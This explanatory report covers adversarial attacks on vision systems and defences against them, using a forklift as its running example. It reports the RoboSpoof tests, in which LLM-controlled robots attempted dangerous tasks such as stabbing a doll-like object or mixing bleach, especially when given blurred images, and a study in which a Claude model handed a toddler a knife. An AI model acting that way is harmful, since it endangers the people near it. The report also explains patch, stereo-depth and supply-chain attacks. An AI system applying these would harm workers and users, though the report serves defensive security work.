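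P(false sign appears) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With ten independent looks, the two attacks differ greatly in difficulty:

| Success per look | Real sign stays hidden | False sign appears |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.00001% | 89% |
| 50% | 0.1% | 99.9% |
| 90% | 35% | almost 100% |
| 99% | 90% | almost 100% |

An attack that hides a sign in nine camera frames out of ten would seem impressive in a research paper. But if a passing car captures ten frames, and each is an independent chance to detect the sign, the attack would hide it in all ten only about one time in three.

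On a real road the looks are not independent. The sticker, the model and the light are the same each time, so an attack that works on one look will probably work on the next. In the extreme case, the attack succeeds on all ten looks or on none, and memory makes no difference. An attack with 90% success per look would then hide the sign on 90% of drives, and one with 20% success would produce a false sign on only 20%.

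Distance can make an attack less effective than its average success rate suggests. A sticker that covers hundreds of pixels at 5 metres may cover only a few at 50. Suppose an attack hides a sign at nine distances but always fails at the tenth. Its average success rate is 90%, yet the car detects the sign on every approach. An attack that fails at random in 10% of frames would have the same average.

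Published success rates are usually such averages, or they count an attack as effective if it works over most of the approach. When Wang and colleagues recalculated earlier results to allow for memory, some attacks with success rates of roughly 50% to 90% fell to 6.6% or less, even though the attacker had full access to the model. The recalculation also reduced the apparent gain from one design improvement from more than 20 percentage points to about one.

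However, memory can't fully explain the results on the car park roof, because the one car without memory resisted all six combinations and the car that failed to show the stop sign had it. The models in commercial cars may also differ more from the public detectors than academic models differ from each other. Somebody would have to test the same car with its memory switched off to separate the two causes.

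Attacks that make a car detect a false sign have been tested less than attacks that hide a real one. Wang and colleagues tried only to hide signs from the four cars, so the prediction that false signs are much easier is still based only on calculation for those cars. They list one earlier study that tested false signs on a commercial vehicle, a single Tesla model.

A forklift developer would face the same trade-off. If the truck's software treats a person as present for several seconds after the last detection, a patterned vest is dangerous only if it defeats the detector in every frame. But a poster of a person then needs to fool the detector only once to slow the truck. Keeping detections in memory is a good choice if missing a worker is much worse than stopping unnecessarily, as it is in the warehouse.

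### Stereo cameras that misjudge distance

An obstacle that appears for only a moment can also make a vehicle brake. Many robots and some vehicles judge the distance to an obstacle with a stereo camera, which has two lenses side by side. The software finds the same point in both pictures and measures how far it has shifted between them. The distance Z is then

Z = f × B / d

where f is the focal length in pixels, B the gap between the lenses and d the shift in pixels. With f = 700 and B = 0.12 metres, for example, an object 10 metres away shifts by 8.4 pixels and one 20 metres away by 4.2. An error of about four pixels can therefore double the estimated distance.

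Bhupathiraju, Ishizue and colleagues (2026), in *Illusion of Depth*, found that simple repeating patterns can cause errors in estimated distance that an attacker can finely control. They tested two standard matching algorithms, three neural networks, a system that combines stereo with lidar, and two popular commercial cameras, the ZED2 and the Intel RealSense D435. On the ZED2, they could make an obstacle seem up to 20 metres farther away or 12 metres closer. In a real-world driving test, half a second of the attack was enough to trigger emergency braking in a popular autonomous driving framework. In simulation, the attack also worked at speeds up to 40 km/h.

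These results are compatible with those for road signs, where most attacks failed, because the two kinds of attack work differently. The stickers relied on different models making similar mistakes. The stereo attack exploits how stereo cameras sample pixels and are calibrated, so it doesn't depend on the mistakes of any one trained model. This is a reason to expect the attack to carry over between products better than the stickers did, though two cameras are too few to confirm it.

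The distances are also maximums, not averages, and the braking test shows that the attack can work but not how often. A finished car may differ from a driving framework, because the manufacturer may add radar or extra checks before the brakes respond. University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026) describes the weakness as previously overlooked and capable of causing an unexpected manoeuvre or even a collision. That is a reasonable warning to designers, but it doesn't mean that vehicles on the road have the fault.

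On a forklift, a much smaller error could matter. If the truck slows for anyone within 4.9 metres, an attack that makes a worker 4 metres away appear to be 6 metres away would make him seem to be outside the warning zone. The detector could still find the worker in every frame, so a test that counted only missed people would record no failure.

### Robots that act on what they see

In some newer robots, a single model takes camera images and a written instruction and chooses the movements, so an error in seeing leads directly to an action, with no separate code to check it. *Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency* (2026) includes a test of one such model, OpenVLA, on a robot arm that had to put a yellow duck in a blue bowl. The arm succeeded in 19 of 20 trials without an attack, 5 of 20 with an adversarial patch, and 16 of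 20 with the patch and a defence. With only 20 trials, the true success rate under attack without the defence could be anywhere from about 9% to 49%.

General-purpose models such as GPT-6 and Claude can now control robots. Robocurve, a start-up that evaluates robots, published the RoboSpoof tests of November 2026, which examined how five of these models react to poor or false images. *Одно мутное пятно на камере — и робот с ИИ хватается за нож* (Antipov, 2026) describes the tests for a Russian security news site. Each model controlled a real two-armed robot and received pictures from three cameras after every movement.

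The researchers gave the models five dangerous tasks, and the right response to each was to refuse. The robot was to stab an object that turned out to be a baby doll, lower a connected power socket into water, pour water into a toaster, mix bleach with ammonia, or make somebody a drink from a bleach bottle. The models saw clear pictures, blurred pictures, or pictures in which the researchers had replaced the dangerous objects with harmless ones. For example, an apple replaced the doll, and the bleach bottle carried the name of an ordinary drink.

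| Camera pictures | Trials in which the model attempted the task |
|---|---|
| Clear | 81 of 300 (27%) |
| Blurred | 263 of 300 (88%) |
| Replaced | 291 of 300 (97%) |

Replacing the pictures is an injection attack, and the 97% figure is weak evidence about the models' judgement. When the picture shows an apple, agreeing to cut it is a reasonable response to false information. To prevent the attack, a designer would have to protect the path between the camera and the model, because the model has no other source of information about whether the object is an apple or a doll.

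The results for blurred pictures are more worrying. The models had too little information rather than false information, and most of them went ahead anyway. Gemini 4 Argon attempted the dangerous tasks in 45% of blurred trials, and the other four models (GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1) attempted them in 97% to 100%. An attacker wouldn't need machine learning to cause this, and grease on a lens might cause it by accident. But the researchers blurred the pictures from all three cameras, so one dirty lens would probably have less effect.

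Antipov notes that the percentages measure attempts, not injuries. The bottles were empty, the socket had no power, a separate model judged the robot's behaviour, and nobody checked where the objects ended up. All five tasks were dangerous, so a robot that refused every instruction would have got a perfect score. A high refusal rate under blur would be less impressive if the robot also refused harmless tasks, which a useful robot has to carry out even in poor light.

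Even with clear pictures, the models attempted more than a quarter of the tasks. *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026) found a similar weakness without any attacker. The researchers gave the five latest generally available Claude models six everyday scenarios, first in writing and then with the models controlling a simulated robot. The models almost always behaved well in writing, but when controlling the robot they often misunderstood their surroundings. One model, Haiku 5.5, brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations. The researchers designed the scenarios to expose failures, so 30% isn't an estimate of how often this would happen in a home.

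Someone attacking such a robot may therefore only need to recreate a situation the model already handles badly, such as a poor view of a dangerous object.

### Who can reach a deployed model

An attack that works in a test matters only if someone can carry it out on the deployed system. Between April and July 2023, Grosse and colleagues asked 271 practitioners what access outsiders had to their models. About half of the participants had models in production, and 9.2% worked for car makers or their suppliers. The survey covered all kinds of AI, not only vision.

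Only 4.1% of participants, about 11 people, reported that outsiders could both inspect the model and submit inputs to it, which is the access the strongest attackers have. The share rises to 34.6% when it also includes systems where outsiders could submit inputs but not inspect the model. Both shares may be too low, because they are percentages of all 271 participants, a quarter of whom left at least one access question blank.

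Many systems also limited the number of inputs. In the survey, 36.5% of participants said that outsiders could submit none, and about 16% allowed fewer than 100. About 24% allowed at least 1,000, and most of those set no limit. The black-box attacks that NIST describes typically need fewer than 1,000 queries, so roughly a quarter of these systems would allow enough queries for such an attack. Grosse and colleagues conclude that researchers too often study attackers with a moderate number of queries, the least common situation in practice.

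Anyone in view of a camera can query its detector, but a participant who thought of access as a login or a web address could truthfully answer that outsiders can't. The attackers in the road-sign tests submitted no queries to the cars before putting up their stickers. The 34.6% figure therefore probably underestimates how many vision systems in public places accept inputs from strangers, although those strangers may get far fewer attempts than users of a website.

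Attackers may find it easier to reach the data and models that developers build on. Only 6.6% of participants said their training data was publicly accessible. But among those who kept it closed, fewer than half said they used no data from public sources, and 10% got more than three-quarters of their data from public sources. An attacker could tamper with these images before the developer downloaded them. Of all participants, 48.1% took a third-party model and trained it further, while only 24.3% said they used no third-party models. The survey doesn't show that anyone had tampered with these models or data.

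### Tampering with the software around the model

Developers who download a model usually download software to run it too, and attackers have already exploited this. In December 2024, attackers inserted a cryptocurrency miner into official releases of Ultralytics, a Python package that many developers use to train and run YOLO detectors. They got in through the automated process that built and published the package, so the malicious code was in the version users installed but not in the project's public source code. The maintainers removed the first two bad releases, and the attackers then published two more with a stolen upload key.

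The attack used the victims' computing power to mine cryptocurrency and did not change their detectors' output. But code that runs on a developer's computer can usually do much more. On the machine where the forklift's developer trains the detector, it could copy the near-miss clips, replace the weights or raise the confidence threshold so that the truck fails to detect people.

The stickers usually failed on the four cars because they had to fool each car's model separately. A tampered package avoids this problem because it runs on every computer that installs it, whichever detector the developer has chosen.

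## Which protections must be chosen before a vision system is built?

A developer who learns of the stereo-camera attack after delivering forty trucks can send out new software if the trucks accept updates and their computers have spare processing capacity. But adding a radar would require taking every truck out of service. Nobody appears to have measured how much harder each protection becomes to add after delivery, so the order in this table is based on engineering reasoning.

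| Protection | Main threats it answers | Work needed to add it after delivery |
|---|---|---|
| A different type of sensor with an overlapping view | Evasion, a covered or blinded lens | New hardware, wiring and tests on every truck |
| Authority to slow or stop the truck | Any failure that the software can notice | Changes to the drive and brakes, then new safety tests |
| Records of where data and weights came from | Data poisoning, backdoors | Often impossible for old data, which leaves retraining |
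| Signed updates | False updates | A visit to each truck, or one last unsigned update |
| Spare computing power | Threats that nobody has found yet | A new computer on every truck |
| Query limits | Model theft, black-box attacks | A software change |
| Logging | Denied changes, unnoticed attacks | A software change, if the truck has enough storage |
| Monitoring | Attacks in progress | A software change and staff time |

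### Choices that are hard to change later

A second sensor helps most if it works on a different principle. Two identical cameras running the same person detector would probably both miss someone wearing a pattern printed to confuse it, but the pattern should not affect a radar, which measures reflected radio waves. The sensors also have to cover the same area so that each can check the other. Gupta and Passerone rated radar as harder to attack than a camera, but they did not measure attacks on vehicles.

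The vision system must also be able to act when something is wrong. Automatic slowing is optional on the Yale truck, and a truck without it can only alert the driver. Improving the detector later will not make that truck slow down when the picture disappears. In the RoboSpoof tests, the models attempted dangerous tasks in 88% of trials with blurred pictures. A simple rule that halts the arm when the picture is too blurred would have prevented many of those attempts without a better model.

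Data records are hard to create after a system is built because people forget, contractors leave and files lose their names. In *SecMLOps*, a framework for securing machine learning from design to operation, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested how bad labels affect a pedestrian detector. They moved each pedestrian label, with 10% probability, to something else, such as a tree or a streetlight. This raised the share of pedestrians the detector missed, averaged over nine settings that allow different numbers of false alarms, from 9.9% to 21.7%. A developer that knows who labelled each photograph can remove one contractor's work and retrain. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues also recommend a signed record of each model's training data and a checked reference set at least a tenth the size of the training data. They present both as policy and did not measure whether either would have caught the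 bad labels.

For signed updates, each truck needs the developer's public key and code that uses it to check every update before installation. The signature proves who released the software but doesn't prove that it is harmless. A signature added at the end of the Ultralytics build process, for example, would have covered the malicious code too, so the developer also has to protect the build process. Each truck needs room to store the previous version in case it has to revert.

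Protections that the developer adds later need spare computing power. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues report that their protected detector took 47 milliseconds per picture instead of 39. Checks on incoming pictures took 5 to 8 milliseconds, and monitoring used 2.3 gigabytes of memory and 12% to 15% more processor time. They attribute the slower detector to adversarial training, which is odd because that method changes a network's weights, not the number of calculations. They took these measurements on an Nvidia A100, a data-centre chip much more powerful than anything a forklift is likely to carry.

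Whether such delays matter depends on the sensor's range and the brakes. Suppose a truck travels at 10 km/h (2.8 metres per second) and brakes at 2 metres per second squared. It needs v²/2a, or 1.9 metres, to stop. If it detects a person 4.9 metres away, the remaining 3 metres give the whole pipeline just over a second to react. The truck travels 2 centimetres in an extra 8 milliseconds. The extra memory could be a bigger problem, because a cheap onboard computer may not have 2.3 gigabytes free.

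### What can wait

Query limits slow down attempts to copy a model or attack it by trial and error. They suit a web service, where the operator can use NIST's figure of fewer than 1,000 queries to set the limit. They do little to protect the model in a forklift that a competitor can buy, or to stop transfer attacks.

Logging is also easy to add if it covers only logins and changed settings. Saving images takes storage, and the detector's own log won't include a person the detector missed. A team that wants evidence of evasion therefore has to plan for a second source, such as clips saved whenever another sensor reports an obstacle that the camera doesn't. Whoever monitors the system can then compare the two sensors' results over weeks. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues recommend tracking the detector's confidence and changes in its input, but did not test how many attacks this would reveal.

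### Training on attacked pictures

The model itself falls between the two groups. A developer can replace its weights with an update, but the best-studied way to make the model resistant to attack is expensive and affects the system's everyday performance.

Adversarial training means training on pictures that the developer has attacked. Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, write it as

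min over θ of Σᵢ [ max over ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε of L(f_θ(xᵢ + δ), yᵢ) ]

where θ is the network's weights, xᵢ a training picture, yᵢ its correct label, δ the alteration and L the loss, a number that grows as the answer gets worse. The inner part looks for the most damaging alteration within the limit ε. The outer part adjusts the weights to reduce the damage. In practice the two alternate:

1. Calculate how each pixel affects the loss.
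2. Move every pixel a small step in the direction that increases the loss, then bring any pixel that has gone too far back within the limit.
3. Repeat this a few times, then update the weights using the altered picture.

Each attack step takes about as much computation as an ordinary training step, so adding ten attack steps to each ordinary one makes training take roughly eleven times as much computation. Wang, Li and colleagues cite a range of 3 to 30 times.

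RobustBench, a public leaderboard, tests defended models with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. The table shows the leaderboard's best results as of April 2026 for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which contain tiny pictures in 10 and 100 classes. The two rows for ImageNet, which has larger photographs in 1,000 classes, come from *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), a comparison of 186 models from the same leaderboard, and from Wang, Li and colleagues. "Clean accuracy" is accuracy on unaltered pictures.

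| Test and limit | Model | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | No defence | 94.78% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Best defended | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | Best defended | 75.22% | 42.66% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | Most robust in Bunzel's comparison | 78.80% | 62.12% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | Largest model of Wang, Li and colleagues | 83.9% | 71.0% |

Adversarial training works against the kinds of alteration it prepares a model for. The best result on CIFAR-10 is about 30 points higher than the 44.04% scored by an influential 2018 model, but it may not rise much further. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), who trained the current record-holder, predict in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* that current methods will level off near 90% even with unlimited computing power. *The Impact of Scaling Training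 Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) attributes this limit partly to altered pictures that people also misread. Progress on the leaderboard has also slowed. Bunzel found no model on it newer than 2024.

The ImageNet record required a network with a billion weights and more than five billion training samples. Wang, Li and colleagues cut most of the computing by training first on shrunken pictures with weak attacks, then briefly on full-size pictures with stronger attacks. Even so, they used about 12 times as much computing as the previous best. A forklift developer can't train at this scale, but it can download a robust model and train it further. It still has to decide early whether to do so, because the most robust models are large and the truck's computer has to run them.

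Robust models also make more mistakes on ordinary pictures. Bunzel compared each one with an undefended model of the same or a similar design and found that accuracy on ImageNet was 8.5 percentage points lower on average. The gap would be larger against today's best undefended models, which reach 91%.

A forklift's vision system can miss workers even in ordinary pictures. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues protected their pedestrian detector with adversarial training and three other methods, and measured its miss rate on street scenes from German cities.

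| Condition | Miss rate, unprotected | Miss rate, protected |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 9.9% | 11.4% |
| 10% of labels moved | 21.7% | 12.8% |
| One-step pixel attack | 35.6% | 14.9% |
| Two pixel attacks combined | 61.4% | 22.8% |

The 1.5-point increase in the miss rate without an attack is small, but the increase depends heavily on how large a change the model is trained to resist. In a separate comparison, training against changes of up to 0.02 (on a scale from 0 to 1) raised the miss rate without an attack from 11.3% to 16.35%, and training against changes of up to 0.04 raised it to 23.65%. At the higher limit, a warehouse that has never had an attack would be accepting about twice as many missed people to prevent one. The attacks in the table were also simple and applied to digital pictures, and a determined attacker would do better.

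### Why resistance to one change need not extend to another

The limit in the formula determines which changes the model is trained on. With p = ∞, an attacker may change every pixel a little. With p = 1, the limit applies to the sum of all the changes, so an attacker can leave most pixels alone and change a few completely. A network trained only on small changes across the whole picture has had no training on large changes to a few pixels.

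Wang, Li and colleagues trained their best model only on the first kind of attack. Its robust accuracy was 71.0% on that kind, 70.4% with p = 2 and 46.7% with p = 1, where the limit of 75 let the attacker change 75 colour values from 0 to 1. Earlier models trained in the same way did worse on both unfamiliar kinds, so more data and larger networks help resistance carry over to attacks a model wasn't trained on. But the best model still lost about a third of its robust accuracy with p = 1, even though the attacker had to obey a limit on pixel change.

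People in a warehouse don't limit themselves to the image changes a defence was designed to handle. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* cites work in which shifting an image's colours, with brightness unchanged, cut a network's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to below 10%. It also lists moving or rotating the picture among the weaknesses. *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (Chattopadhyay, Basit and colleagues, 2025) concludes that no single defence covers every threat.

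### Proofs for small changes

Certified robustness replaces the test with a proof. The best-known method for large networks is randomised smoothing. The software adds random noise to a picture many times, classifies each noisy copy and takes the most common answer. Suppose the noise follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the winning answer has a probability of at least pA, and every other answer has a probability of at most pB. Then no alteration smaller than

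R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

can change the winner. Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function, and the size of an alteration is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to every colour value.

The proof works because a small alteration to a picture barely changes the distribution of its noisy copies, so too few of the network's answers can change to overturn the majority. More noise makes the old and new distributions overlap more, but it also makes the pictures harder to recognise.

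With σ = 0.5, pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1, the two Φ⁻¹ terms are 1.28 and −1.28, so R is about 0.64. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. Spread evenly, an alteration of size 0.64 changes each value by 0.64/√150,528, or about 0.0017 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is less than half of one of the 255 brightness steps. An attacker who put the whole alteration into one value couldn't change it from 0 to 1. A sticker of 20 by 20 pixels that changes each value by 0.3 has a size of about 10.4, which is 16 times R, so the proof doesn't cover it.

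More computing power doesn't help much. If 1,000 noisy copies all receive the same answer, the developer can be 99.9% confident only that pA is at least 0.993, which gives a radius of 1.2. Even if 100,000 copies all receive the same answer, the radius is only 1.9, and processing them one after another at 39 milliseconds each would take over an hour for a single picture.

Other methods calculate limits on the network's output directly. RobustBench lists a small network that is provably robust on 32.24% of CIFAR-10 pictures at 8/255. Attacks reduce its accuracy to 32.64%, so the proof covers nearly all the pictures it still classifies correctly under attack. However, the network classifies only 44.73% of unaltered pictures correctly, which is too few for most uses.

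### Proofs against patches

Some proofs cover printed patterns. They assume that an attacker can change only a limited area of the image, but can put any pattern there. This describes a sticker on a sign much better than a limit on how much each pixel can change.

PatchCleanser, which Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal published in 2022, runs the classifier on the picture several times, each time with a blank mask over a different part. The masks overlap so that at least one hides the patch completely, wherever it is. If the classifier's answers differ, the software adds a second mask to find out which answer to trust. If the first mask already hides the patch, the answer stays the same wherever the second mask goes, but an answer caused by the patch changes once the second mask covers the patch. The proof therefore holds for every picture that the classifier recognises correctly under all pairs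 of masks.

On ImageNet, PatchCleanser classified 83.9% of unaltered pictures correctly. It could guarantee its answer for 62.1% of pictures against one square patch covering 2% of the picture, which is about 32 pixels wide in a 224-by-224-pixel picture. Newer networks that cope better with hidden areas would probably improve both figures.

This would be hard to use on the forklift. When a worker is close, a pattern across his chest can cover far more than 2% of the picture, and a person detector has to find people in the picture rather than give the whole picture one label. At 39 milliseconds per mask, the first round of 36 masks alone would also take 1.4 seconds, and the truck has to brake within about a second. A faster computer could process the masks together if the developer had fitted one.

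### Why many published defences failed

Without a proof, the developer has to rely on tests, and researchers have often tested their own defences with attacks that were too weak. According to RobustBench, there are more than 3,000 papers on the subject, but it is still unclear which approaches work. Its CIFAR-10 list includes four defences published in 2019 and 2020 whose robust accuracy fell to between 0% and 1.35% under AutoAttack. All four still classified around 90% of ordinary pictures correctly, so testing accuracy on ordinary pictures would not have revealed the weakness.

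Many attacks follow the gradient, which measures how each pixel affects the loss. A common fault in defences is gradient masking, where the defence makes the gradient useless without reducing the number of images that fool the network. The classic example is defensive distillation, which trains a network on the softened outputs of another. In the original results, as reported by Chattopadhyay and colleagues, it cut attack success from 95% to below 0.5% and shrank the gradients by a factor of 10³⁰. In 2017 Carlini and Wagner adjusted their attack to avoid the vanishing gradients and succeeded every time.

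Even good methods can have this fault in some versions. *Auto-ART* (2026), which describes a system for automated robustness testing, notes that later work found gradient masking under certain settings in TRADES, a widely used form of adversarial training. The version of TRADES on the leaderboard still scores 53.08%, so the method has held up.

In a sound test, the attacker knows the defence and adapts to it. The tester designs the attack against the finished, protected system, not the undefended model. The tester also needs several kinds of attack, including some that don't use gradients. One defence on the leaderboard scored 18.5% under AutoAttack but 7.4% after testers ran AutoAttack's gradient-free attack 30 times from different starting points. Another fell from 71.28% to 64.20% when testers transferred attacks from the model it was built on. It also helps to check the attack by raising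 the limit on changes to the picture until the attacker can change it completely. If accuracy doesn't then fall to nearly zero, the attack is broken and the test shows nothing about the defence.

Tailoring an attack to a defence used to take an expert a long time, which is the reason RobustBench gives for relying on a standard set of attacks. AI agents can now do part of this work by reading a defence's code, writing an attack and running it. In 2025, the AutoAdvExBench benchmark found that agents could break most simplified textbook defences but only a minority of those in researchers' original code. Coding agents have improved greatly since then. A team should assume that an attacker with little expertise can use an agent to write a tailored attack, and should have an agent attack its own defence before release.

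### Can a developer add robustness later?

Engineers sometimes claim that nobody can make a finished vision model robust. If this were true, the model, like the sensors, would have to be chosen early. Two proposals for adding protections to a finished model test this claim.

MeanSparse suppresses small variations inside a network by adding an operation after adversarial training. RobustBench has results for three networks with and without the operation.

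| Network | Without MeanSparse | With MeanSparse, AutoAttack | With MeanSparse, strongest known attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-94-16 | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| CIFAR-10, RaWideResNet-70-16 | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-70-16 | 42.66% | 44.78% | 42.25% |

All three gains disappeared when testers calculated gradients using a smooth substitute for the added operation. The original networks might also lose a point or two to attacks designed for them, so MeanSparse may not have made anything worse, but the table no longer shows that it helps. The most robust ImageNet model in Bunzel's comparison also uses MeanSparse, so that model's 62.12% may be too high.

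Neddo, Atindama and colleagues (2025), in *Elytra*, propose security patches for large vision models, much like those for ordinary software. They leave the original weights alone and train a small adapter beside them. If W is a table of weights, the patched model uses

W + AB

where A and B are two narrow tables. For a W of 1,000 by 1,000, with A and B each 16 wide, the developer trains 32,000 numbers instead of a million. Over a whole network, Neddo and colleagues trained 99.7% fewer weights than with a conventional method that gave similar protection, and up to 15 times faster than retraining.

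They tested two networks on cropped photographs of road signs. These are the results for one of them, Google's ViT:

| Model | No attack | Repeated pixel attack | Square patch | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 97.74% | 75.14% | 89.14% | 73.65% |
| Adapter for square patches | 98.98% | 75.84% | 98.45% | 75.38% |
| Adapter for AutoAttack | 98.99% | 98.51% | 93.57% | 97.92% |
| Five adapters merged | 59.30% | 53.09% | 52.31% | 53.97% |
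| Five adapters trained in sequence | 99.42% | 98.82% | 98.70% | 98.37% |

The adapter for square patches gave almost no protection against pixel attacks, another case where resistance to one attack didn't carry over to a different one. When Neddo and colleagues trained adapters separately and then merged them, the adapters interfered with each other, and the model performed much worse even without an attack. Training each new adapter on top of the earlier ones solved this. The order of training hardly mattered, which is useful for a developer who can't know which attack will come next.

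The figures look better than anything on the leaderboard, but they come from an easier test. Neddo and colleagues trained the adapters on attacks prepared against the unpatched model, and nothing indicates that they prepared new ones against the patched model, as an attacker who buys an updated truck would. Neddo and colleagues justify reusing the old attacks with a theorem, but it requires the worst alteration for the current weights, which the old attacks don't supply. Their unprotected model also scores 73.65% under AutoAttack, while RobustBench's unprotected model scores zero at the same limit of 8/255. Road signs may be easier than CIFAR-10, but a gap that large suggests the attack wasn't working at full strength.

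*Elytra* shows that a developer can use few resources to teach a finished model to handle particular attacks it has already seen. This helps when, for example, somebody posts a printable pattern online that hides people from the forklift. *Elytra* doesn't show that the patched model resists an attacker who adapts, so the claim about late robustness still holds for such attackers. *Auto-ART* describes a line of research in which researchers accept this limit and argue that defences should keep adapting to new attacks.

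Such a plan depends on choices made before the system is built. A truck can receive an adapter only if it accepts updates, and its owner can trust the adapter only if the truck checks the signature. Neddo and colleagues acknowledge that the same technique could plant a backdoor efficiently. An attacker who can install a file that small can change how the system detects people without modifying the original weights.

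### Checks outside the model

A team can also assume that the model will sometimes be wrong and add checks that limit the consequences. These checks are ordinary code, so a developer can change them in an update, but they work only if the system has sensors whose readings the code can compare and brakes it can control.

Agreement between sensors is the most powerful check and needs a rule for disagreement. Suppose a pattern makes the camera miss half of the people in its way while a radar misses 2%, and each sensor raises a false alarm on 1% of empty passes. If the errors are independent, these invented figures give:

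| Rule | People missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Slow if either sensor detects a person | 1% | 2% |
| Slow only if both do | 51% | 0.01% |

The second rule is worse than having no camera. The first rule protects people, but anyone who wants to halt traffic only has to fool the easier sensor. In practice, the sensors' errors aren't fully independent, because a worker half hidden behind a rack is hard for both to detect.

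There are few measured results for such checks. In the robot-arm test with the yellow duck, the defence that restored most of the arm's success compared the camera image with readings from the arm's own position sensors, but that was a small test of one robot.

Software that compares detections over time can keep a worker on record after the detector stops picking him up, as some cars do with road signs. This fails if he is already wearing the pattern when he enters the camera's view, because the software has no earlier detection to use.

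Plausibility rules compare a result with what is physically possible. In a camera with a focal length of f pixels, an object h pixels tall at distance Z has a real height of

H = h × Z / f

With f = 700, a worker 1.7 metres tall and 4 metres away is about 298 pixels tall. If an attack makes the stereo camera report 6 metres, the formula gives a height of 2.55 metres. Almost nobody is that tall, so the software can reject that distance and use the shorter one. The rule takes almost no computing time. But a worker who crouches to 1.1 metres would appear to be 1.65 metres tall, and the rule would accept the false distance.

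Each of these checks needs a safe response when it fails. A forklift usually slows down, then stops if the problem continues. A car on a motorway or a robot holding a heavy load may have no safe way to stop at once, so the designers have to decide in advance what it should do with the sensors that still work. The response also has to be tolerable, or the driver will look for a way to switch the camera off.

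## What do laws and standards require?

Some developers must now analyse threats to their vision systems. In Europe especially, the rules depend on whether the camera belongs to a forklift, a car, a hospital or a police force. Laws impose duties, whereas guidance is only advice and standards are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them binding. In a standard, "shall" marks what a company must do before it can claim to comply.

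### "Shall" and "should" in the European AI security standard

*Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), also known as EN 304 223, is a standard from ETSI, one of Europe's three official standards bodies. Its 13 principles cover an AI system from design to disposal. The standard grew out of British government guidance, according to ETSI's *A world first* (2026). The standard applies to deep neural networks, so it covers almost every modern vision system.

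| Subject | Required ("shall") | Recommended ("should") |
|---|---|---|
| Threats | Analyse them and manage the risks | Review the threat model regularly and cover AI-specific attacks |
| Settings | Do threat modelling when a setting is added or changed | – |
| Resistance | Design the system to withstand adversarial attacks, unexpected inputs and failures | – |
| Testing | Include security tests before release | Use independent testers |
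| Outside models | Assess their risks and repeat their evaluations | – |
| Unresolved threats | Developers tell operators, who tell users | Explain the risk, its impact and what to do |

ETSI gives three examples of AI-specific attacks that threat modelling should address: data poisoning, model inversion and membership inference. The list is illustrative and omits evasion, although a separate requirement to withstand adversarial attacks covers evasion under ETSI's definition of such attacks. A team that used the three examples as a checklist for a forklift's vision system could therefore leave evasion by a patterned vest out of its threat model.

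The standard doesn't specify how often a system must withstand an attack. Even the most robust current vision models can't meet the requirement if it is taken literally. ETSI acknowledges that AI systems will carry a higher risk despite their protections. Each developer or assessor therefore has to decide what "withstand" means for a particular product.

The rule on settings is oddly strict. An operator must do threat modelling if a technician changes a forklift's warning zone, yet updating a threat model that has been left untouched for three years is only recommended. A practical solution would be to analyse the whole range of permitted settings once and block anything outside it.

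Operators must apply controls to the risks they find, but they may consider the cost "in line with their corporate risk tolerance". So in the warehouse, the operator would decide how much risk the workers on foot should bear, within the limits of workplace safety law.

#### Threats that the developer cannot resolve

Suppose the forklift's developer knows that a printed pattern can hide a worker and has no reliable defence. The standard requires the developer to tell the operator, who can then include the threat in its own threat model and might add a speed limit. The operator must also tell the end-users. This could help buyers of ready-made systems, who seldom have the expertise to find such a weakness themselves.

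A short warning in a manual might be enough to comply, because a detailed explanation is only recommended. The duty also covers only identified threats, so a developer that never looked for evasion would have nothing to pass on, though it would probably have failed in its duty to analyse threats.

The warning may not reach the person most at risk. ETSI defines end-users as people who use the system, which in the warehouse means the drivers. Another category, "affected entities", covers people who are *not* directly affected by the system, which is probably a drafting error. A worker on foot whom the truck might hit fits neither definition.

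### What Article 15 of the AI Act requires

The European Commission's *Article 15* gives the text of that article of the EU's AI Act, which legally requires systems that the Act classes as high-risk to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. They must resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to change the systems' use, outputs or performance by exploiting weaknesses.

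Article 15 requires developers, where appropriate, to take measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control data poisoning, tampering with pretrained components, adversarial examples or model evasion, attacks on confidentiality, and flaws in the model. "Where appropriate" leaves room for judgement, and the article sets no minimum robust accuracy. It doesn't mention threat modelling either, but developers can hardly choose measures suited to the risks without analysing those risks. Article 9 separately requires a documented risk management process.

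*Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) notes that a model's output can change unexpectedly for adversarial or non-adversarial reasons. Article 15 of the Act covers errors and faults in its fourth paragraph and attacks in its fifth. It is unclear which paragraph applies to the forklift driver who tapes over the camera to earn a bonus, because he is an authorised user and may not count as an "unauthorised third party". A careful developer would plan for his behaviour anyway, because the Act's risk management rules include reasonably foreseeable misuse.

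### Which vision systems count as high-risk?

A vision system can become high-risk in two ways: through a use listed in Annex III of the Act, or as part of a product that EU safety law already regulates. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, postponed the rules for both groups:

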